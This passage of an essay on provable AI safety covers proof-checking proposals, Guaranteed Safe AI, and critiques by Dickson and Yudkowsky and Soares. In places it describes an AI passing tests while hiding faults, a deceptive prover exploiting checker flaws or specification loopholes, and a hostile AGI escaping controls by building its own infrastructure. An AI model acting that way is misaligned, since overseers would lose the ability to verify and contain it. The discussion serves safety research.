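The tests may also miss a fault every time. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series in which version t passes tests 0 to t and fails the next one, so adding a test at each stage never reveals the failure. Such a series is unlikely to arise by accident, but a system with information about the tests and a reason to pass them could behave in much the same way. The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a restricted environment, which was sensible because the benchmark measured programming skill, not safety.

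### A clever prover and a simple checker

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should use capable AI to find proofs of safety and simple programs to check them. The AI can be far more intelligent than the checker, and nobody has to trust it, because an invalid proof will fail the check.

This works because finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone who can multiply can check the result by hand, without knowing how Cole found it or being as good a mathematician.

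Intelligence helps a system search for proofs, and by 2026 language models were already writing proofs about software. But an intelligent prover trying to deceive people would look for a flaw in the checker, like those Lean's developers had to fix in 2026. It might also satisfy the specification in a way its writers never intended. The checker can't detect that because it compares the proof only with the written specification.

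Omohundro wants untrusted AI systems to supply proofs with their designs, programs and even individual actions. He doesn't propose to prove that an AGI will always behave well. When a critic asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he replied that his aim was to protect infrastructure. He wants software without security holes, encryption that resists mathematical attack, and hardware that doesn't leak signals. If people could prove that the hardware was secure, they could also limit how much computing power an AI used and stop it from copying itself.

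The critic answered that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure underground or in space, out of reach of these protections. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. He hopes every AI will eventually run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger before then. He suggests networks of sensors that provably report nothing unless they detect a forbidden activity, so that rival countries could accept them without giving away their secrets. The proof could cover what a sensor transmits, but it wouldn't show that people had put sensors everywhere a hidden data centre might be.

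### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call their 2024 framework Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes how actions affect the surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. For a system π and a world model M, the result may take the form

P(π causes harm, according to M) ≤ ε,

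where ε is the highest probability of harm that people are willing to accept.

For example, suppose an AI writes a program to control a boiler. In the world model, the water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute when the burner is on and never warms when it is off. The water starts cold, and the specification is that it never exceeds 90 degrees. If the program reads the temperature once a minute and runs the burner for the next minute only when the reading is 88 or less, the water can't get hotter than 88 + 2 = 90 degrees. This one-line proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is or what its goals are.

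The proof doesn't apply if a valve sticks and the burner keeps running. To guard against this, a system can compare the model's predictions with its measurements and switch to a simple backup when they disagree. But the backup needs a separate way to cut off the fuel, because the program can't close a stuck valve.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the approach since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. Of the three parts, finding proofs had advanced the most by 2026, mostly because language models had improved so quickly. The proofs about kernels, collision-avoidance networks and driving rules were still about systems whose surroundings people can describe in a few pages or less. An AI that gives medical advice or runs a company would need a world model that includes patients, customers and competitors.

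### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson objected to these proposals in 2024, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, so a proof about the physical world could apply only to a rough approximation of it. He also took the limited use of formal verification so far as a sign that it faces serious obstacles.

Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but disagreed about physics. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known theories cover everything in ordinary human experience. These theories hold at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Engineers also have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, and researchers have begun to write parts of chemistry and physics in Lean. Verification has seen limited use, but Omohundro expects it to become more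 common because AI will make proofs easier to produce and attacks more dangerous.

Another critic replied that knowing the fundamental equations doesn't make it possible to calculate with them. Nobody could use quantum theory to predict in detail how water freezes under pressure without first seeing experimental results. According to one participant in the debate, supercomputers can calculate the behaviour of about two nucleons (protons or neutrons) from the underlying theory, while an oxygen nucleus contains 16. He agreed with Omohundro that the known laws determine when water freezes, but he would need an imaginary computer of unlimited power to calculate it directly. Engineers instead choose approximations that suit the job, fit them to measurements, and build in large margins for whatever they have left out.

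Omohundro's reply is convincing for things that people design. A bridge builder can choose steel with well-known properties and make the beams thicker than necessary, just as a self-driving car can keep a longer gap than its formula requires. The proof then needs only a safe upper limit on the forces rather than an exact account of every atom.

Dickson's objection is much stronger for things that nobody designed. Suppose an AI proposes a new DNA sequence, and the specification is that the sequence must never harm human health, even indirectly. A proof would have to cover every way it might affect the body, other organisms and their evolution. Nobody knows what margin would be enough, because small changes to a sequence can have large effects. A guard could compare the sequence with a list of known dangerous ones. That would block familiar threats, but a more intelligent designer is more likely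 to find a threat that isn't on the list.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, they say that a proof of safety isn't attainable, giving the rowhammer attack as one reason, and that they don't ask for one.

MIRI's earlier work on Löb's theorem may have given a different impression. But Yampolskiy quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, warning as early as 2013 that "provable safety" should not be taken as a 100% guarantee, because people can never be certain that their formal reasoning contains no errors. Yampolskiy also reports that Yudkowsky distinguished two meanings of "impossible". It can mean that someone has proved a thing impossible from stated axioms, or just "I can't see any way to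 do that". Yudkowsky said he had always used the word in the second sense.

Yudkowsky's pessimism doesn't depend on an impossibility theorem, so refuting Yampolskiy's argument wouldn't refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers grow AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them, and that a superintelligence would give people no chance to correct a serious mistake. A proof that a kernel confines its programs would address only part of this concern, since people would still want to act on what the confined system told them. But the lack of a proof doesn't establish that disaster is likely. That depends on what goals training produces in particular AI systems and whether people can detect bad ones in time, and theorems about all programs can't settle either question.
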